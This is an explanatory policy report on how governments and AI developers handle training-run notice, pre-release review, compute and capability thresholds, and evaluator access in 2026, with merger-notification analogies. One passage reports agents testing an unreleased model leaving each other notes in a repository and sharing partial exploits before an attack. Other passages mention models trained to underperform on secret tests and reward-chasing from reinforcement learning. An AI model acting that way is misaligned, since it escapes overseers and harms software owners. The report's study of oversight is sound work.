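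Based on what Kaplan disclosed four days later, Sacks's figure of 10^27 operations is at least ten times too high for most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. It may be right for the largest runs, such as the pretraining run Anthropic plans to start in January 2027, which Nesov guessed will take about 1.5 × 10^27 operations. If every leading model were near 10^27, California's existing threshold would cover them all, and lowering it to 10^25 would add only less capable ones. But the existing threshold already misses leading models, so the case for lowering it is stronger than Sacks allowed.

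A threshold of 10^25 FLOP would cover more of these models, though possibly not all of them, since Kaplan did not say how far below 10^26 the smallest were. It also would not solve the problem for long. The framework says that dangerous models may need less compute over time and suggests adding a threshold based on capabilities. At the sixfold yearly rate, a model that needed 10^26 FLOP when Anthropic made its proposal will need 10^25 by about September 2027. An ordinary California law passed in 2027 would not take effect until January 2028, according to Wiblin.

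## US government review before release in 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which told officials to design a new voluntary scheme for examining the most capable AI models before release. Leading developers already let the Commerce Department test some unreleased models under voluntary agreements. The order does not mention training compute. Classified tests of hacking ability determine which models the government wants to see. The scheme can therefore cover a Claude model trained below California's threshold and leave out a much larger model that is poor at hacking.

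### What the order provides

The order came after AI models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, became able to find and exploit serious software flaws on their own. According to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026), officials considered a 90-day review period before settling on 30 days.

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to set up the tests and design a framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs US signals intelligence, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The framework should let a developer ask whether a model "under development" is covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and help choose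 "trusted partners", outside organisations that receive the model early, partly so that they can protect critical infrastructure.

The 30 days are counted back from the release to trusted partners, not from the public release. If a developer planned to release a model to its partners on 10 September and to the public on 1 October, the government could have it from 11 August, 51 days before the public release.

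The order says that nothing in the relevant section authorises a compulsory licence for releasing models. It also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so a developer told that its model is not covered cannot hold the government to that answer later.

The tests assess only cyber capabilities. The order's wording would not cover a model that gave dangerous help with biology but was weak at hacking, although the framework may define covered models more broadly.

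### A framework that nobody outside may read

A White House official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day, staff went through it with companies at the White House. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reported that the companies at the meeting, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, agreed to the arrangement. The White House decided not to publish the framework.

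The framework's contents are known only through people who attended the meetings or heard about them. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. It excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. During the review, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, log everyone who used it and limit its own employees' access.

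Protect Democracy, a non-profit organisation, requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. The government agreed that month to a process for producing documents, but on 30 October it withheld all 30 records it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's index of the records, which includes a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. The government argued that releasing the material could gravely damage national security. This was a firmer position than in August, when an official had suggested that even unclassified parts need not be public. In early November the framework was still secret, and Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the refusal.

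The index also contains the only official evidence of the scheme in operation. It lists 28 messages to AI companies, sent between 25 June and 17 September, that name the partners cleared to use a covered model before release. The government had therefore begun clearing partners five weeks before the framework existed, and it continued afterwards. The index does not include the number of models the government had reviewed.

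A developer might find the refusal reassuring, because the government defended the secrecy of the partners' names, which came from confidential customer lists that companies had given it. Under the draft reporting rule of 2024, a company that volunteered information could not have counted on such a defence. But part of the government's defence rests on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) notes that the Act has already lapsed once and that Congress has since extended it only for short periods.

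### A threshold that developers cannot see

A secret capability threshold changes what a developer can know about its own position.

| | Public compute threshold | Secret capability threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | The developer can estimate which side of the line the run will fall | It can forecast the model's abilities, but does not know the line |
| After training | It knows the total | It knows how the model did on its own tests, but not on the government's |
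| Staying just below on purpose | It can trim the run | It has to guess how much ability to give up |
| Volunteering a model below the line | Under the EU's rules, this brings no ruling | The government can tell the developer whether the model is covered |

A developer whose model is good at finding software flaws may suspect that the model falls just below the threshold, but it cannot check because both the tests and the threshold are classified. The order allows the government to share its assessments "as appropriate", but only a developer that has come forward is likely to receive one. Volunteering the model may therefore be the only way to learn whether it is below the threshold and did not need to be volunteered.

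This gives developers a reason to come forward that no compute threshold provides. It also makes the threshold harder to game, though a developer that asks often enough can work out roughly where the line is. Suppose a company scores its models on its own hacking test and thinks the line is between 40 and 80 points. It submits a model that scored 60 and learns that the model is not covered, so the line must be above 60. It then learns that a model that scored 70 is covered, so the line is between 60 and 70. A third ruling, on a model that scored 65, narrows the range to five points.

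Real rulings would be less informative, because the company's test would only partly match the government's and the NSA could move the line. But a company with many models would still learn faster than one with a single model, which adds to an advantage large companies already have. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that the White House mostly left smaller and open-source developers out of the August preview. People familiar with the talks told Axios that many companies with less advanced systems would probably remain outside the framework. These developers are the most likely to have a model near the line and be unsure which side it falls on. According to Nolan, even companies that work with open models did not know whether they could submit one.

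### Access comes after training

The order refers to models "under development", so a developer could in principle describe a run before starting it or submit a partly trained version. In August, however, officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. This makes sense for testing, since results from an early version may not apply to the final one, but it gives the government no advance notice of training runs.

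Suppose a company starts pretraining in January, finishes post-training in May, uses the model internally over the summer and gives it to trusted partners in September. The government would first get access in August. If the company had sent a voluntary advance notice in December, the government would have had eight more months to prepare tests and warn the owners of vulnerable software. But it would have learned much less about the model from the notice than from 30 days of access.

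The company could also have problems well before August. Nolan reports that OpenAI's researchers traced the July attack on Hugging Face back to early May, when agents testing an unreleased model began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. The agents later shared partial exploits and divided up the work. A review tied to the release date could easily start too late to catch such activity. The reported limits on employees' access would apply only during the review, when staff could already have used the model freely for months.

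### The directive to Anthropic

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government showed that it could also act without a developer's consent. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that at 5.21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June the company received an export-control directive requiring it to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Protect Democracy's memorandum says that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security gave the company 90 minutes. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to be sure of complying.

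According to Anthropic, the letter did not explain the security concern in detail. The company understood that someone had shown the government how to bypass Fable's safeguards. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and found that it exposed a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could also find. The company later said the directive followed a report of Amazon researchers bypassing the safeguards (MLex, *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5*, 2026). The government has not published the directive, so Anthropic's account of the reasons is largely unchallenged.

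The government first let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June Anthropic announced that Commerce had lifted the controls and that the company would begin restoring access the next day (post reproduced in Willison, 2026). Most customers therefore had no access to the models for 19 days.

Anthropic says it spent weeks before the launch testing Fable's safeguards with the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private organisations. Commerce still issued the directive, using its separate power over exports. The order's statement about licensing did not prevent this, because it means only that the order itself authorises no licence.

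The episode is only weak evidence that volunteering information is dangerous, because the government acted on a third party's report, not on anything Anthropic is known to have disclosed. It does show that testing before release has limits, since weeks of joint work did not prevent a dispute over a weakness that outsiders found. A 30-day review might not have prevented it either.

Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a statute and through a fair, transparent process based on technical facts.

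### OpenAI's limited release

OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6 while the Anthropic models were offline. On 26 June (MLex, *OpenAI announces 'limited preview' of GPT-5.6 at White House's request*, 2026), the company announced that it had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities. It said it would begin the release, at the government's request, with a small group of trusted partners whose participation it had disclosed to officials. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026) described a stricter arrangement in which the administration approved customers case by case.

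General release followed on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. In another Axios *Scoop* (2026), published on 8 July, a White House official denied that the government had cleared the model. The official said that no permission was "required or granted" and that companies alone decided when to release their models.

That may be legally right. OpenAI also presented the limited release as voluntary, though DW quotes it as saying such a process should not become "the long-term default". But OpenAI agreed to the request while its main rival's best models were offline by government order, and it could reasonably have expected similar treatment if it refused. Mondaq had warned that participation might be close to compulsory in practice. The two episodes support that view for the largest companies, at least in the weeks before the framework was complete.

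They do not show that a smaller developer would feel the same pressure. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that its model is covered. If it asks, it waits a week for a ruling and, if the model is covered, another 30 days for the review. The expected delay is

7 + 0.2 × 30 = 13 days

If it stays silent and the model is covered, suppose there is a one in four chance that the government forces the model offline for 19 days. The expected time offline is

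0.2 × 0.25 × 19 = 0.95 days

Asking would be worthwhile only if a day offline after launch hurt the company about 14 times as much as a day's delay before it. That could be true for a company with hundreds of millions of users, many of whom might leave, but is unlikely for a start-up with few customers. The probabilities and the week's wait are invented, and a company could reduce the delay by preparing its launch during the review. The calculation also overstates the benefit of asking, because it assumes that a developer that asks is safe from a later shutdown, which Anthropic was not.

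### Should the criteria be public?

The government's case for early access is that a model that finds flaws in widely used software will help whoever gets it first. If American agencies and the operators of hospitals, banks and power grids get it a few weeks early, they can repair some of those flaws before foreign militaries or criminals exploit them. TechSpot reported that this was why the administration wanted intelligence agencies to identify threats during GPT-5.6's limited release.

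There are also reasons to keep the tests secret. An attacker could learn from detailed tasks which abilities the NSA considers most useful, and a developer that knew the tasks could train its model to do badly on them while leaving the underlying skill intact. Officials also said they were withholding the framework because it was still evolving, according to The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026).

Critics mostly accept that some secrecy is necessary. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, called review before release reasonable in principle. But she pointed out that American export controls have long set public limits, such as encryption key length, while the government's assessment methods stayed classified. She wanted the government to publish the kinds of capability that trigger a review, so that a developer could predict, before training finished, whether its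 model would be covered. She also wanted written reasons for each decision, a way to appeal, and a deadline after which the developer could release the model by default.

More than 25 organisations from the left and the right asked the White House in September to publish the framework. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, told Fortune that the administration was in effect building a licensing regime. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, argued that a civilian agency should run the reviews so that the public could see and question them.

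De Mooy's distinction between criteria and test questions is persuasive. Telling developers that the government is interested in models that can break into a defended network without help would reveal very little, since every leading company already tests for this. The government has a stronger reason to hide the exact threshold, because a company that knew the threshold could aim just below it. With a public first screen based on compute or published tests, developers would know when to contact the government, and the classified tests could settle the difficult cases. Developers could game this screen too, but falling below it would matter less if the government still accepted such models for review.

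Secrecy also makes the scheme difficult to judge. De Mooy asked for annual figures on how many models the government had reviewed, for how long and with what result. Without them, outsiders cannot tell whether the scheme reaches below its own threshold, that is, whether developers volunteer models that turn out not to be covered.

### What the September accord asks of companies

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, subtitled the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The companies are SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

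Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes four layers of control. Each company monitors its models during training and deployment for dangers such as hacking and help with biological weapons. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and fixes any problems. An outside auditor also checks the monitoring, and an independent committee of the company's board receives the reports.

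None of these layers includes notice to the government before training or release, so a signatory could start its largest training run without telling any official and still keep every promise in the accord. The auditors' findings go to the board. The accord has no enforcement mechanism, although Trump called it "morally binding" (Baker Botts, *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy*, 2026).

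The accord may still make later notices easier to check, because a company that monitors its runs and pays an outside auditor to examine the monitoring will have records that an authority could request. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to appoint the internal teams and auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. The White House's account of the meeting gives no compute threshold for the controls, so it is unclear whether they will cover smaller runs.

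### A Senate bill for compulsory access

Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, proposed a compulsory alternative on 21 July. His Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act would require developers to give the NSA access to a frontier model at least 21 days before putting it on the market. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) explains that developers would have to hand over the model's weights and the software needed to run it. Developers would also have to enter the model in a public register kept by NIST, the federal standards agency.

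The NSA would test the model and offer guidance, but the developer would not need approval and could ignore the guidance. It could release the model after 21 days even if the tests were unfinished. After a seven-day warning, a developer that refused access would face a fine of at least $100,000 for each day the model remained available without the NSA's guidance. For a model that earned $10 million a day, the minimum fine would be 1 per cent of revenue. The public register might put more pressure on a large company than the fine, because customers and journalists could see that a model was missing from it.

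Like the executive order, the bill defines frontier models by what they can do. It would cover any model that performs well, or that someone could modify to perform well, at tasks posing serious risks to national security, the economy, or public health and safety. These tasks include much more than hacking. A board based at NIST would develop the tests and revise them over time.

Developers would still have difficulty telling whether a model just below the line was covered, especially as whether it "could be modified" depends on how hard someone tries. But under a compulsory rule, a wrong guess would have serious consequences. A cautious company would register models it was unsure about and submit them to the NSA, so the rule might bring in more sub-threshold models than the present voluntary one. The extra submissions could overwhelm the testers, and the 21-day limit would run out even if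 the NSA had not looked at them.

The bill would require a developer to register a model before release but not to give notice of a planned training run, so the developer could train the model and use it internally for months without informing anyone. King & Spalding thought the bill was unlikely to pass in its current form before the congressional session ended.

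## Anthropic and OpenAI disclose training plans and measurements

No US law requires a developer to announce a training run before it starts, but Anthropic announced one on 30 November 2026. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had delayed pretraining of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour fits human intentions and values. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Amodei said no safety or security incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

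Anthropic has not said how much compute the run will take, so outsiders cannot tell whether it will pass California's threshold. Nesov's guess of 1.5 × 10^27 operations is far above that threshold, but he had overestimated earlier Claude models. If Anthropic expects the run to pass 10^25 FLOP and means to sell the model in Europe, it must send the European Commission a compute estimate, regardless of what it tells the public. The announcement is still a useful example of voluntary notice, because Anthropic decided what to put in it, and a developer with a smaller run could publish a similar one.

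### What Anthropic disclosed about the run

The table compares press accounts of the announcement with the eight kinds of information on Belfield's list.

| Belfield's list | Anthropic's announcement |
|---|---|
| Start and end dates | Start in January at the earliest; no end date |
| Expected compute | Not given |
| Training data | Work on the data to improve alignment; no description of the data |
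| Expected capability and risk | A general warning that AI may soon be able to build its own successors; no forecast for this model |
| Plans for monitoring the run | More staff for monitoring; checks on how easy new training methods are to monitor |
| Cluster location, owner, power source and size | Highly restricted clusters for the most sensitive models; no location or size |
| Security measures | The restricted clusters; more than 18,000 internal security issues fixed; a plan to replace outside software |
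| Evaluation teams, their resources and time | Outside evaluators in general; no test schedule for this model |

Anthropic gave the most detail about its security efforts, which a company can describe without helping competitors much. It gave almost no quantities, and the start date was the only figure it gave of those Belfield wanted recipients to check against each other. By Nesov's guess at the compute, the run would take almost a year on 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at half their rated speed, or about five weeks on a million. Without knowing the compute or the cluster size, a testing institute could not tell whether to expect the model in the spring or the following winter.

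Outsiders also have little means of checking the start date, and Anthropic alone decides when its preparations are good enough. Tech Trenches' critical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining begins.

The post also shows that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" on 26 October, in the prospectus for its stock market listing. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so the post's author believes that Anthropic did delay something. The prospectus is therefore better evidence of the delay than the essay, though it gives even less detail about the run.

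Being a listed company can also discourage disclosure. thezvi thought securities law might keep Anthropic from publishing technical measurements until 14 December, when restrictions on its public statements after the listing were due to end. Investors could challenge each number or ask why it was not in the prospectus. Anthropic published some on 4 December anyway, but a more cautious company might have waited.

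### Risk assessment before training

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the essay that announced the delay, proposes legislation rather than leaving such disclosures to each company's discretion. The legislation would be based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, speed limits on AI that builds its own successors, and wider measures to control the pace of progress. The essay rejects a halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable.

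The first principle has the most bearing on advance notice. Companies would have to assess the risks in alignment, monitoring and security before they began to train a new frontier model or use it internally, according to Mathur. Regulators could block training and internal use as well as commercial release. Oversight would begin months earlier than under SB 53 or the White House scheme. But an assessment would work as advance notice only if the company had to send it to someone before the run. If the company could keep it on file until an auditor asked, the authority might not learn of the run until it had finished.

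Amodei prefers thresholds based on capability to caps on compute. As Tech Trenches describes the plan, a government agency would set the thresholds and could block models that crossed them without matching safeguards. Capability thresholds could cover an efficient model that reached the frontier with 9 × 10^25 operations, which is below California's threshold. But before training, the company would have to rely on a forecast of the model's capability. A company that expected its model to fall short of the frontier might start without an assessment, and if the forecast proved too low, an authority would find it hard to tell whether the company had made an honest mistake.

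When a new model advances the frontier, Anthropic now waits 14 days before using it for research on more capable models, though it exempts safety research. Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days. The wait would come after training, so if developers also had to report the end of training, an authority would have 60 to 90 days to examine a model it had not known about.

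### Objections to Amodei's plan

thezvi supports compulsory risk assessments but doubts that a law could stop companies from gaming them. He notes that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 and has a separate policy of its own, which he takes as a sign that it will give the law one document and use another "for real". An assessment written before training would be especially easy to game, because it would consist largely of forecasts, and a wrong forecast does not prove dishonesty.

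Tech Trenches makes a similar complaint about the 14-day wait. Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety research, and Amodei's essay did not say that anyone would log which jobs used the new model. Amodei also wrote that self-regulation by big technology firms is not enough on its own. He meant this as an argument for legislation, but it applies equally to his company's voluntary rule.

Other critics think the plan would protect the companies that are already ahead. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, argued that companies with many lawyers would write the rules and then shut others out. He also objected that Amodei had proposed nothing to restrain the officials who could stop a model. Tech Trenches adds that a company that has just completed an $81 billion share offering can afford government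 tests and resident evaluators more easily than a newcomer trying to reach the frontier.

The cost argument is as weak against a written assessment as it was against Belfield's notice. It is stronger against tests and evaluators, because smaller companies would not pay proportionally less for them. The waiting period might even help challengers if Congress copied Anthropic's rule and covered only models that advance the frontier, since a company that was still catching up would not have to wait.

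### OpenAI's proposal to limit pretraining loss

OpenAI disclosed a measurement of its models instead of a plan for the next one. In November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's pretraining loss since GPT-3.5 in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text that it did not see in training. For each token in a test text, the computer looks up the probability *p* that the model gave to the correct token. Using natural logarithms, the usual choice, the loss is

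average of −ln *p* over all the tokens

GPT-3.5's loss on a test set of OpenAI's own code was about 0.99, the same as if it had given every correct token a probability of 37 per cent. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at a loss of about 0.76, which corresponds to a probability of 47 per cent. Perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss, falls from 2.7 to 2.1 over the same range.

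Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, though he does not know what they will be. He proposed that developers agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross a limit until they reach a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example of a milestone was a successor to current methods of monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering.

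This proposal is attractive for runs below a compute threshold because better training methods let a developer reach a given loss with less compute. A loss limit of 0.69 would apply equally to an efficient run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP and a run a hundred times larger. A developer can also forecast the loss of a full run from smaller ones, so it could include the forecast in an advance notice. A METR researcher quoted by thezvi, writing in a personal capacity, considered loss much better than compute alone for this reason, though perhaps not exactly the right measure.

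Comparing companies is harder because they test on different texts and split them into tokens differently. Microsoft avoided this problem by using OpenAI's test set, with permission, and splitting the text the same way. Its MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819, close to the score of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft suggested that other companies might have to report loss per byte of text instead of per token, and agree on new test sets.

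### Kaplan's reply and what loss leaves out

Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December and published his company's own loss curve. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining. His main objection to using it as a limit was that it does not reflect reinforcement learning. To show this, he compared the loss of several models with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. IT之家 reports these figures for OpenAI's models:

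| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that a model's loss usually indicates the least it can do, not the most.

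Kaplan also thought developers would adapt to a limit on loss. They could pretrain a smaller model and rely more on reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores or pursue unintended goals. The resulting model could be within the limit but highly capable and less trustworthy.

Pachocki had already conceded that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases capability without lowering loss, and he never proposed relying on loss alone. Kaplan wants to use a capability index, direct tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. The two therefore disagree mainly about how much weight to give to loss.

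Kaplan's numbers also show that a capability forecast made before pretraining can be far too low. Suppose a developer gave notice of a run that it expected to match GPT-4o's loss, and so forecast GPT-4o's capability score of 127. If it then applied post-training as effective as o3's, the finished model would score about 149. This 22-point error is more than twice the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, even though GPT-4.5 had a much lower loss.

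An authority that receives a forecast based on pretraining should therefore treat it as a minimum. The developer could make the forecast more useful by describing the reinforcement learning it plans and how much similar training improved earlier models. It could also send a second notice before a large new round of post-training. The second notice would be particularly valuable for a sub-threshold run, because post-training could bring the model to the frontier while total compute stayed below the threshold.

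### Outside evaluators at Anthropic

Kaplan also wanted auditors inside companies to verify measurements of models that outsiders cannot use. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) had already committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "employee-like access" so that they could check its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models. Amodei compared these evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks.

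The first embedded evaluator was Accenture, a consultancy. Anthropic wrote in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that embedded evaluators would be able to watch models during training and speak directly to employees. METR followed in October. Six of its staff received office space, company hardware and access to internal systems broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can publish without prior approval, but Anthropic may redact material such as customer data and some details of model architecture.

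People with that access could probably learn about a run that no law requires Anthropic to report, whatever its compute, from internal documents or the staff training the model. They would be much less likely to tell anyone outside. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute and training information as examples of what the company could not share publicly. METR may publish its findings on risks, incidents and safety practices, but it would have little reason to mention a small run that showed no sign of danger. The comparison with banking also fails here, because a bank supervisor works for the regulator and passes on what the regulator needs to know.

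An earlier METR review, separate from the embedded programme, shows that evaluators can learn a lot that they may not be able to publish. From 12 August to 29 October, METR studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German version of the report, METR saw pretraining measurements, the compute used for training, test results for internal models and forecasts for future ones. This covered much of what Belfield would want in a notice. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

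Anthropic's Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them with the same argument the company later used when it refused to give a House of Commons committee the full report, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR still concluded publicly that Anthropic's public August risk report understated how much the company's progress was accelerating, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. An outside evaluator can therefore correct a company's account even when it cannot publish the supporting numbers.

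Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people could not keep up with a frontier developer's risk reviews, training records and test results. They would have to choose what to read, and small runs would probably be a low priority. thezvi reports that developers have not given evaluators all the access they promised, partly to protect intellectual property.

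Accenture's independence is also open to question. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reported that Anthropic pays for the work and that Accenture is the largest business user of its programming tool, Claude Code. Anthropic said that pooled or government funding would be better. The arrangement also depends on an invitation, so it gives no information about developers that choose not to invite evaluators.

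### What compute-allocation figures would reveal

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also proposes three measurements that frontier developers could publish: how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company allocates its compute. The compute measurement includes the share used for AI research and development, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

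These figures would not reveal a typical sub-threshold run. Suppose a company has the equivalent of a million H100 chips and uses 10,000 of them for three weeks to train a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP. The run uses 1 per cent of the chips for three of the quarter's 13 weeks, or about 0.23 per cent of the company's compute for the quarter. Even a run of 9 × 10^25 FLOP on 100,000 chips for the same period would use only 2.3 per cent. A reader might notice a change of that size from one quarter to the next, but could not tell whether it came from one large run, many small experiments or the generation of synthetic data. An evaluator with the company's job records could tell these apart.

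## Mergers and military exercises below notification thresholds

AI reporting rules are too new, and the reports too secret, to show how developers behave just below a threshold. Two older systems give better evidence. American companies have had to notify the government of large mergers since the 1970s, and European states have promised to notify one another of large military exercises for about as long. Mergers and troop movements are hard to hide completely, so researchers can also study those below the threshold.

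### What happened when the merger threshold rose

Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies planning a merger above a certain size must notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice, then wait 10 to 30 days before completing it. The agencies use this time to decide whether the merger would harm competition and whether to try to stop it. Smaller mergers don't require notification, but they are still subject to competition law, so the agencies can challenge them if they learn of them, much as the European Commission can designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk.

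A 2001 amendment raised the merger notification threshold from $15 million to $50 million, according to Truth on the Market's *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden* (2019). Notifications fell by 70 per cent. The threshold has risen with the economy since 2005 and is now $134 million, according to Microeconomic Insights' *How to Get Away with Merger*.

The amendment created a natural experiment, because companies had to report a $30 million merger in 2000 but not a year or two later. *Stealth Consolidation* (Wollmann 2019) compared these newly exempt mergers with larger ones that companies had to report throughout 1994–2011. It also separated mergers between competitors, which are the most likely to raise prices, from the rest.

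The second comparison matters because the number of mergers rises and falls with the economy. Suppose that after 2001 small mergers between competitors rose by 40 per cent, while other small mergers and both kinds of large merger rose by 10 per cent. A boom would explain a 10 per cent rise in all four groups. The obvious explanation for the other 30 points, which appear only in small mergers between competitors, is the loss of antitrust scrutiny.

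These figures are invented, but Wollmann found the same pattern. Among newly exempt mergers, those between competitors rose sharply and outpaced the rest. No such gap opened among larger mergers. He attributed effectively all of the rise to companies responding to weaker scrutiny. The American Economic Association's *Stealth consolidation under weakened antitrust laws* (2019) estimated that the change brought more than $50 billion of US output under merged ownership in ten years.

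Investigations of newly exempt mergers fell almost to zero, although the agencies could still investigate them. This result probably carries over to AI, because an authority that no longer receives notices is unlikely to make much use of its powers below the threshold. There is no public record of the European Commission designating a model below 10^25 FLOP.

The rise in mergers between competitors is weaker evidence of how AI developers would behave. Wollmann thinks the main benefit of notification is deterrence, because competitors who expect the government to block their merger never propose it. Current AI laws rarely let an authority block a training run, so developers have less reason to avoid giving notice. The comparison would be closer if Congress adopted Amodei's proposal to let regulators stop training.

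Truth on the Market, a blog on competition law and economics, objected that the study counted mergers and did not show that they had harmed competition. A later paper, *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* (Kepler, Naiker and Stewart, 2023), partly answered this objection by finding that prices and profit margins rose at both the buyer and its competitors after acquisitions just below the threshold.

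### Deals priced just below the threshold

Kepler and colleagues also found direct evidence that companies game the threshold. If companies ignored it, the number of deals should change smoothly with their value. Instead, there were about 40 per cent more deals in a narrow band just below the threshold than this pattern predicts. These deals also tended to have contract terms that gave the parties more room to negotiate and assign a lower value.

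Suppose a buyer pays $45 million at once and promises another $20 million if the target's new product succeeds. With a threshold of $50 million, the companies must report the deal only if the promised payment counts. In 2020 the FTC ordered the five largest American technology companies to disclose a decade of acquisitions. Wollmann notes in *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers* that many of the unreported deals would have exceeded the threshold if it had counted debt, deferred pay and payments that depend on later milestones.

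A developer would not get below a reporting threshold by moving compute from pretraining to a later round of reinforcement learning, because the AI Act and California's SB 53 count both. Synthetic data and distillation are closer parallels to a deferred payment, because those laws count the compute used for them only in part or not at all.

Some mergers below the threshold do damage even though no one manipulated the price to avoid reporting. *Stealth Mergers and Investment Outcomes* (Aggarwal and Baxamusa, 2025) looked only at targets listed on a stock exchange, whose value the parties can hardly manipulate. Compared with reported mergers, the unreported ones led to less research spending, fewer patents and less investment, both at the buyer and at its competitors. A rule that caught every manipulated price would still have missed these mergers. Similarly, a rule that counted compute perfectly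 would still miss AI models efficient enough to be trained below the threshold.

### Companies that stopped publishing their prices

Notification thresholds also affected what companies told the public. Lawyers warn clients that announcing an exempt merger can draw the authorities' attention to it. In his later paper, Wollmann examined more than 123,000 American mergers and found that about 60 per cent had no published price. Researchers had generally left these mergers out of their studies, partly because they assumed they were too small to matter.

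Before 2001, the numbers of mergers with and without a published price moved together. Afterwards, the number without a published price grew by nearly 50 per cent relative to the number with one. Mergers between competitors also became more common among those without a published price, as they had among the newly exempt mergers.

Wollmann worked out some of the missing prices from company accounts. American accounting rules require listed companies to report how much cash they spend on acquisitions each year. If a company spent $60 million on two acquisitions and published a price of $25 million for one, the other must have cost $35 million. Most of the prices he recovered were between $10 million and $100 million, so many of these mergers would have needed notification under the original law. He estimated that exempt mergers between competitors affected $273 billion of output where the price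 was published and $385 billion where it was not, so earlier estimates had missed more than half of the total.

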